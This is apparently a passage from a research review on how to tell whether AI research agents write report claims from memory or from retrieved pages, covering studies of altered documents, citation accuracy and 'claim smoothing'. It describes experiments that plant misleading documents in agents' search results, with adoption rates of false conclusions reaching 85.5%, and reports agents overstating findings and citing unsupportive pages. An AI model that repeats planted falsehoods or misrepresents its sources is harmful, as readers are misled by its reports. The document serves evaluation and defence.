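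The 6.2% is consistent with the earlier finding that search agents rarely answer hard questions correctly without retrieving the key document. But the closed-book scores show that models know more of these answers than that figure suggests, so a low gap-filling rate doesn't mean that a model has nothing to recall.

Missing evidence may restrain agents less than contradictory evidence does. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes a test of agents that use tools to carry out tasks. Withholding a decisive record made them 37–45 percentage points less likely to act, though they still acted in about half of those runs. Altering a record so that it ruled out the action made them 55–70 points less likely to act. The researchers could alter the record in only 22 of the 43 cases, so the two ranges aren't strictly comparable. Acting without a record also isn't the same as writing from memory.

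### When the false page reaches a research agent

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (July 2026) comes closest to the full test, because its agents searched and wrote long reports. The researchers chose a false conclusion for each of 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench and checked it against authoritative sources. They then placed misleading documents supporting it among the agent's search results. The agents ran on two open-source frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each. The researchers counted a report as adopting the false conclusion only if the report endorsed it rather than just mentioning it.

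None of the reports adopted the false conclusion without misleading documents, but an average of 54.7% did with one. The researchers also varied when the misleading documents appeared, using up to three. Adoption averaged 40.5% when the documents appeared in the first search results and 44.2% when they became available during later searches. It rose to 85.5% when they appeared only in the last results, just before the agent wrote its report.

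Agents that saw the documents earlier had more time to find evidence against them, which probably explains part of this increase. But the conditions also differed in how likely agents were to see a false document. During the later searches, a false document appeared only if it matched a query, while in the last condition the researchers added the documents directly to the results.

To separate seeing a document from believing it, the researchers split the adoption rate into two parts:

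adoption rate = share of runs that retrieved a false document × share of those runs that adopted the conclusion

For the model Intern-S1-Pro, this was 72% × 76.4% = 55% in WebThinker and 94% × 80.9% = 76% in DeerFlow. Most of the difference came from how often each framework retrieved a false document. The test with altered facts needs the same split, because a page the agent never saw can't have influenced its report. For that reason, *Bridge Evidence* (2026), a study of search agents, analyses only documents the agent received.

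The models could recognize these documents as misleading when checking them was the only task. Five models with web search, including all three that ran the agents, had checked each document, and the researchers kept only those that all five classified as misleading. The agents still adopted false conclusions from these documents in their reports.

Telling DeerFlow to treat retrieved information as unverified until it found reliable support lowered its adoption of the false conclusion from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model. Gemini Deep Research received the documents as local files and adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three.

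### Too trusting and still writing from memory

These adoption rates don't establish that agents generally follow their pages and rarely write from memory, because the test scored only one conclusion per report. Some of the false conclusions were also about things that don't exist, such as an invented feature in a real chemistry program. The model might have doubted such a feature, but it had no remembered fact to give instead. The researchers didn't collect closed-book answers, so we can't calculate a memorization ratio from their results.

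An agent can trust every page it reads and still write much of its report from memory. Suppose a report on the manufacturer makes 100 claims. The pages cover 70 of them, and the agent follows the pages every time, even when one is false. It finds support for 10 of the other claims with another search and writes the remaining 20, a fifth of the report, from memory.

GPT-5.6 Luna did something similar in Wang and Song's labelling test, where it never gave a remembered label that contradicted the text but often gave one when the text had no answer. Training an agent to follow its pages more closely could therefore make it more likely to repeat their false claims without stopping it from filling gaps from memory, so the test needs the version with the facts removed as well as the altered one.

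### What can distort the results

The agent may find the true fact on another page. If one page in the set still has 12,000, an agent that writes 12,000 may have copied it. On the live web, telling the agent to avoid certain pages isn't enough. In *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026), researchers told agents not to use a particular Wikipedia article, but 33.8% of Perplexity's statements and 23.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's cited it anyway. (Two other agents never did.)

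A frozen collection solves this only if researchers change every mention of the fact. *AgentWebBench* (2026) has agents write reports for 331 queries from a fixed collection, but that collection contains about 87 million English pages. The pages also date from 2022, so a recent model may remember a newer headcount than any of them gives. A smaller collection is easier to alter completely but less like the web.

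Altering a document can also change what the agent retrieves, which can make the results misleading. *A Control Architecture for Training-Free Memory Use* (2026) describes a system that retrieves stored notes to help a model solve maths problems. On one problem set, after the researchers edited some notes, only about 1% of reruns retrieved the same notes as before. Correcting notes seemed to lower accuracy by 3.0 points, but it raised accuracy by 1.5 points when the researchers held retrieval constant.

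Researchers can avoid this by replaying a saved search. *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) repeated an agent's saved tool calls up to a chosen point, then continued with two versions of the text from the same web page. For the manufacturer, the replay would have to stop before the agent first reads the headcount, or its notes would already contain 12,000 from the unaltered pages. Replaying the search also removes any influence memory had on the queries, so researchers would also need runs in which the agent searches freely. Each version needs several runs because the same input doesn't always produce the same output.

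Implausible edits give the model a reason to reject the page. In one of Aharoni and colleagues' altered passages, Brazil borders Poland, Slovakia and Hungary. A model that answers "Ukraine" instead may be using those clues as well as its memory. To reduce this problem, researchers can keep new figures within a normal range. They can also make two altered copies with different values, as in *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026). For example, one set of pages might give 9,000 employees and another 10,500. If the reports match whichever figure the pages contain, the agent is clearly using the pages. If they match only one of the altered figures, the other may have looked wrong to the agent.

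An agent may also be right to reject an altered page. Suppose it reads 9,000, remembers 12,000 and writes that the page gives 9,000 but that other information suggests a higher figure. A scoring system that counts this answer as a failure would reward agents for accepting figures without question. The scorer should record which source the agent gives for each figure, and count 12,000 as misreporting only if the agent cites an altered page for it.

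Aharoni and colleagues trained a model to give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory. When the passage had been altered, the two answers differed in 81.5% of cases. Researchers could also choose facts that change over time, such as a headcount, and date the altered pages after the model's training ended. An agent would then have little reason to prefer the older figure it remembers.

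Asking the model where its answer came from would be simpler, but the evidence that models can answer correctly is mixed. In *Context or Knowledge* (2026), a model that had answered "Tokyo" from an altered document still attributed the answer to the document after the researchers removed the document, so it wasn't just checking its answer against the text in its context. But this doesn't show that a model could correctly trace a hundred claims in a report, and Naphade found that one model usually couldn't identify the document that had influenced its answer most.

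### What is still missing

No study seems to have combined closed-book answers, consistently altered pages and claim-by-claim scoring in long, cited reports. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* uses long reports but has no closed-book answers and doesn't score original and altered facts. Tighidet and colleagues used carefully paired documents but only short answers, and Gu and colleagues' agents answered questions and followed links instead of writing long reports.

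We don't yet have a memorization ratio for research agents' reports (the 16.7% in the example is only an illustration), and the work of preparing the documents may be one reason. Preparing the documents and questions for *MemoReason* took about 200 hours, or two hours per article, and people had to correct almost half of the question-and-answer pairs that an AI agent had drafted. In the audit by Venkit and colleagues, GPT-5 Deep Research listed about 18 sources per answer. At two hours a page, preparing the pages for one such report would take about 36 hours, although changing a few facts should be quicker than replacing every name and number.

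## How can a reader tell that a cited claim came from memory?

A reader of a finished report can often show that a cited page doesn't support a claim, but can rarely prove that the claim came from memory. They have the text, its links and sometimes a log of what the agent searched for and opened, but they can't alter the pages and run the agent again. They can still estimate how likely memory is by looking for signs that are probably more common in remembered claims and by ruling out other origins.

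### Signs in the text

The table gives an invented example of each sign.

| Sign | Page 3 | Report citing page 3 | Has a study tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim has more detail than the page | "We make pumps at several plants in Ohio" | The company makes pumps at four plants in Ohio, the largest in Dayton | Partly, in summaries and short labels |
| The claim fits an older state of the world | "9,000 employees (March 2026)" | The company has 12,000 employees | Yes, but without isolating memory |
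| The claim is the best-known version, and the page gives an unusual one | "An employee, not the founder, designed our first pump" | The founder designed the company's first pump | No, it's a conjecture |
| The page shares only a topic or name with the claim | A company history with no headcount | The company has 12,000 employees | Not as a sign of memory |
| The claim uses standard wording found in many older texts | "Other brands sell the pumps we build" | Contract manufacturing is an arrangement in which one firm produces goods for another | No, it's a conjecture |

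A specific detail that is true but missing from the cited page is better evidence of memory than a false one. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) reports that about 30% of the entities (such as names and places) in one model's summaries were not in the source text, and that more than half of these were correct. Pure invention would rarely be right that often, so many of the correct ones probably came from memory or inference.

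But a model can leave out a detail that it recalls reliably. The three models that Wang and Song tested recalled celebrities' ages correctly more than 97% of the time, yet two of them never added an age that wasn't in the text.

Readers can test outdated claims most directly, by checking whether the cited page contradicts them. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that had changed after February 16, 2026, the latest training cutoff reported for any of their models. They gave seven model configurations the same ten search results for each of 223 facts, which always included a page with the current value. When a question asked for a source, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of the 694 attached to current answers.

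Research agents do sometimes link an outdated claim to a newer page, but the claim may not come from memory. In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna confirmed that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive five months after Enrique Lores had replaced him. It had run one search, opened no pages and cited an outdated article on PayPal's site. The prompt had also named Chriss, so the model could have taken the name from the prompt, the search results or its memory.

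In *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2023) come closer to isolating memory. They had people evaluate summaries of documents newer than the models' training data, and found that what the models had stored in training significantly affected how faithful the summaries were.

It can also be hard to tell whether a model's training data predates the new value. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models had more than one partial cutoff, possibly from different stages of training, and that the cutoff a model reports for itself may be wrong.

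A claim that repeats the best-known version of a fact may have come from memory. This is based on a related finding that some models in Jeripity Venkata's conversation test gave up their answers less readily on well-known subjects. But most web pages also repeat the best-known version, so the agent could easily have read it on another page.

A cited page that matches a claim's topic but doesn't support it is, by itself, only a weak sign that the claim came from memory, because such citations are common. In the audit by Onweller and colleagues, 93.7% of GPT-5.4's citations led to a page on the right topic, but fewer than half supported the claim. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that retrieval by similarity produces such citations. A search on whether a treatment relieves a symptom will return papers that mention both, whatever those papers found.

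A cited page that contradicts the claim may be a stronger sign that the claim came from memory. *MagTrace* (2026) examined citations for claims about magnetic order, a property of materials. When the model answered without searching, 17% of the cited abstracts contradicted its claim, compared with 5% after a single search and 7% for a full agent. But a model that answers without searching must also recall its citations, whereas a research agent can attach a remembered claim to a page it has just retrieved.

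Standard wording could be a sign that a cited claim came from memory, because common definitions appear many times in a model's training data. A reader can search the web for a distinctive phrase from the claim, but finding it in older texts won't show whether the agent remembered it or read it on one of those pages.

Claims written from memory usually have a citation too. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) altered dates and numbers in the passages given to models, and counted a claim as remembered if the model repeated the original date or number. In the four largest of the six models, 89–100% of remembered claims had a citation, about the same as for claims that followed the passages.

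### Other ways to get the same result

The agent may have taken the claim from another page rather than from memory. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, examined wrong answers to questions about changing facts. They checked whether the system had retrieved the evidence it needed, then gave the model only that evidence. If the model answered correctly but failed again when they added the other retrieved pages back, they classed the error as distraction.

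Distraction was the main problem for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a related test, one misleading page lists Taylor Swift as having the most Album of the Year wins "among artists". An agent that drops those two words will produce a famous name that looks like a memory, even though it came from the page. But distraction doesn't rule out memory, because irrelevant text made two small models rely more on memory in tests by Fu and colleagues.

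The claim may also come from a search snippet or a page title. Walters and colleagues report that when GPT-5.6 Luna used its own web search, it answered 53.6% of the prompts it searched for without opening a single page. A snippet can contain text from an older version of the page, so the reader may not find the text that the agent saw.

Abbas and colleagues had the same problem in their experiment. At first, they changed the values in the passages but not in the titles. In 31–95% of the claims they attributed to memory, depending on the test, the original value was still visible in a title or the question. After they corrected this, the share of claims attributed to memory fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B.

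A misreading can look like memory too, but a misread number will match the model's closed-book answer only by coincidence.

### Claims that go further than their sources

An agent can also make a claim stronger or simpler than its sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls this smoothing. For example, if page 3 reports that a new pump used 12% less power in one factory trial, the smoothed version would be "The new pump uses less power".

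They measured smoothing in reports by seven systems on 125 questions from four collections:

1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, along with their hedges and conditions.
2. For each conclusion, one agent looks through the cited documents for support, and another looks for limits and contrary findings.
3. The program groups the evidence by aspect, such as performance or cost, so that findings on the same point can be compared.
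4. GPT-5 scores the conclusion by how much it would have to change to fit the evidence.

A score of 1 means the conclusion needs no change, and a 2 means it needs a caveat. A 3 means something important has to change, such as the conclusion's scope. A 4 means the conclusion has to be much narrower or openly mixed, and a 5 means it has to be replaced. The table shows results for the largest collection, which has 65 questions about AI research.

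| System | Average score | Scored 3 or higher | Scored 4 or 5 | Cited pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.93 | 27.4% | 2.3% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.95 | 28.9% | 3.2% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.36 | 51.5% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| QUEST | 2.50 | 55.2% | 11.6% | 73.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.52 | 59.5% | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| DR Tulu | 2.57 | 61.3% | 7.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93.4% | 35.3% | Unknown |

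The ranking is more reliable than the percentages. Two of the researchers scored 73 claims, and GPT-5's scores were within one point of the first researcher's on 93% of them. But that researcher gave a 3 or higher to only 62% of the claims that GPT-5 scored that high. Claude Sonnet 4.5, tried as an alternative judge, gave Luna's claims an average of 2.88, while GPT-5 gave them 1.71. Every judge ranked the three systems in this sample in the same order.

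A smoothed claim can look like a remembered one because a finding often reads like a textbook statement once its conditions are dropped. One report claimed that models based on self-attention need "substantially fewer parameters" and are less prone to overfitting. The cited evidence showed some advantages, but only in particular comparisons, and the claim scored 4. The agent may have generalized from those comparisons or recalled a general statement from training, and a reader can't tell which from the score.

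In a follow-up experiment, Singha Roy and colleagues had two models write their reports again. They varied whether the model received the full text of the documents it had cited, and whether the prompt included an instruction to state the conditions behind each result and not go beyond them. The table shows the share of claims scored 3 or higher.

| Model | Original | Instructions only | Documents only | Both |
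|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 26% | 23% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61% | 44% | 51% | 25% |

This suggests that agents often leave out a claim's limits because they haven't seen the later part of the page that states them, or haven't been told to respect them. Memory could still be a cause, because the same documents and instructions would also discourage a model from adding what it remembers.

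### A checking procedure

A reader who suspects a claim can work through four checks:

1. **Read the cited page.** Include the title, tables and captions, and look for an archived copy from the time of the report.
2. **Search the agent's log for the fact.** Try different wordings and number formats, and note where the fact first appears.
3. **Ask the same model without documents.** Turn off search and ask several times in new conversations, without mentioning the figure.
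4. **Remove the page and run the agent again.** Do this several times, and remove any other page that contains the fact.

Most readers can do the first check. The others depend on whether the product shows its log, lets users turn off search, and lets them control which pages the agent can retrieve.

| Check | Outcome | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Cited page | The page supports the claim | The citation is correct, but the origin is undecided |
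| Cited page | The page contradicts the claim or doesn't contain it | The citation is wrong, and memory is one possible reason |
| Log | The fact first appears on another page, in a snippet or in the user's request | The agent could have taken it from there |
| Log | The fact first appears in the agent's own plan or reasoning | It came from memory, inference or invention |
| Log | The fact appears only in the report | The same, if the log is complete |
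| Same model without documents | It gives the same answer each time | The claim could have come from memory |
| Same model without documents | Its answers vary, or it declines | Memory is less likely |
| Page removed | The claim remains | The agent didn't need the page |
| Page removed | The claim disappears | The page probably contributed, either as the source or by prompting the model to recall the fact |

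An automated support check can't replace reading the page. Abbas and colleagues tested four programs that check whether a passage supports a claim, and none could usefully distinguish remembered claims from the others. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passages contained the claimed value for none of the 35 remembered claims and for 96.5% of the others. A person looking for the value would have caught all 35, so the programs must have missed the contradictions. The researchers attribute this failure to models citing passages that agree with what they wrote, but no passage in this experiment could agree with a remembered claim, because the researchers had replaced the original value everywhere.

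Logs vary in how much they show of what an agent read. Gemini Deep Research's API returns no browsing steps. The search results that Claude models receive are encrypted, so an outsider can see which pages the models fetched but not what they read in the results. The low figures for Claude in the first smoothing table may therefore understate how much the models read. QUEST opens most of the pages it cites, but a second model reads them and passes on only extracts.

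Even with a complete log, a reader has to separate page text from text the agent wrote, much as Hirsch and colleagues did when they traced sentences through agents' notes. An automated audit may not separate them strictly. When Zhan and colleagues check an agent's intermediate claims, they let the judge accept "universally accepted common knowledge" that no retrieved source states, so a textbook fact the agent remembered could pass.

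A log can also show that the agent remembered a page's address. *FrontierFinance* (2026) reports that 26.7% of the pages Claude Fable 5 tried to read were on sites that hadn't appeared in its earlier searches. The model probably recalled those addresses, but it could still have taken its facts from the pages that loaded.

Asking the model without the documents shows whether it can produce a value from memory, but not whether it did so when writing the claim. When Abbas and colleagues tested models with altered passages, the models could produce the original value without the passages for 33–84% of the claims that came from memory, but also for 10–60% of the claims that followed the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value in 220 cases, yet it still followed the altered passage in 191 of them.

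Removing a passage is also a weak test of whether a claim came from memory. Abbas and colleagues measured how much less probable a claim became without each passage, expecting a smaller drop for remembered claims. For a random pair of one remembered and one passage-based claim, this measure ranked the two correctly only 54–67% of the time, depending on the model, where 50% is chance. A model that copied a fact from the missing passage can often still get it from another passage or from memory.

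When the cited page and the model's memory agree, a reader can't tell which one a claim came from. If page 3 gives a figure of 12,000 that the model also remembers, removing the page doesn't help, because the agent can still write the number from memory even if it had originally copied it. To find out which source the agent used, someone has to change the number on the page and see whether the agent writes the new one.

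### Estimating the chance of memory

Bayes' rule combines a sign with how common remembered claims are to begin with:

chance of memory given the sign = (prior × rate in memory cases) ÷ [(prior × rate in memory cases) + ((1 − prior) × rate in other cases)]

The prior is the probability that a claim came from memory, as judged before the reader notices the sign. Suppose, using invented figures, that the prior is 20% and that the sign appears in 60% of claims from memory and 10% of other claims. Of 100 claims, 20 would come from memory, and 12 of those would show the sign. Of the other 80, 8 would show it. So 12 of the 20 claims with the sign, or 60%, would come from memory.

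The result depends heavily on the prior. Abbas and colleagues attributed 1.2–15.7% of claims to memory, depending on the model. With their 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B as the prior, the same sign gives only a 35% probability that a claim came from memory. A reader who has already found that the page doesn't support the claim could reasonably use a higher prior, because that finding rules out many of the claims that came from the page.

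A reader can update the estimate by asking the model for the value without giving it the passages. In the Qwen2.5-7B results, the model could produce the value this way for 29 of the 35 remembered claims (83%) and 191 of the 390 others (49%). If those rates apply to the claim in the example, a matching closed-book answer would raise the 60% to about 72%, and a failure to match would lower it to about 34%. This assumes that the sign and the closed-book answer are independent once we know where the claim came from. They may not be, because a well-known fact is more likely both to match the model's memory and to appear in its best-known version.

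Whether 34% is enough to act on depends on how bad each mistake is. If missing a remembered claim is c times as bad as questioning a sound citation, Abbas and colleagues show that flagging a claim is worthwhile when the chance that it came from memory exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + c). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and their detector never got above 45% in any model. If a miss is three times as bad, the threshold drops to 25%, and the claim at 34% is worth checking against another source.
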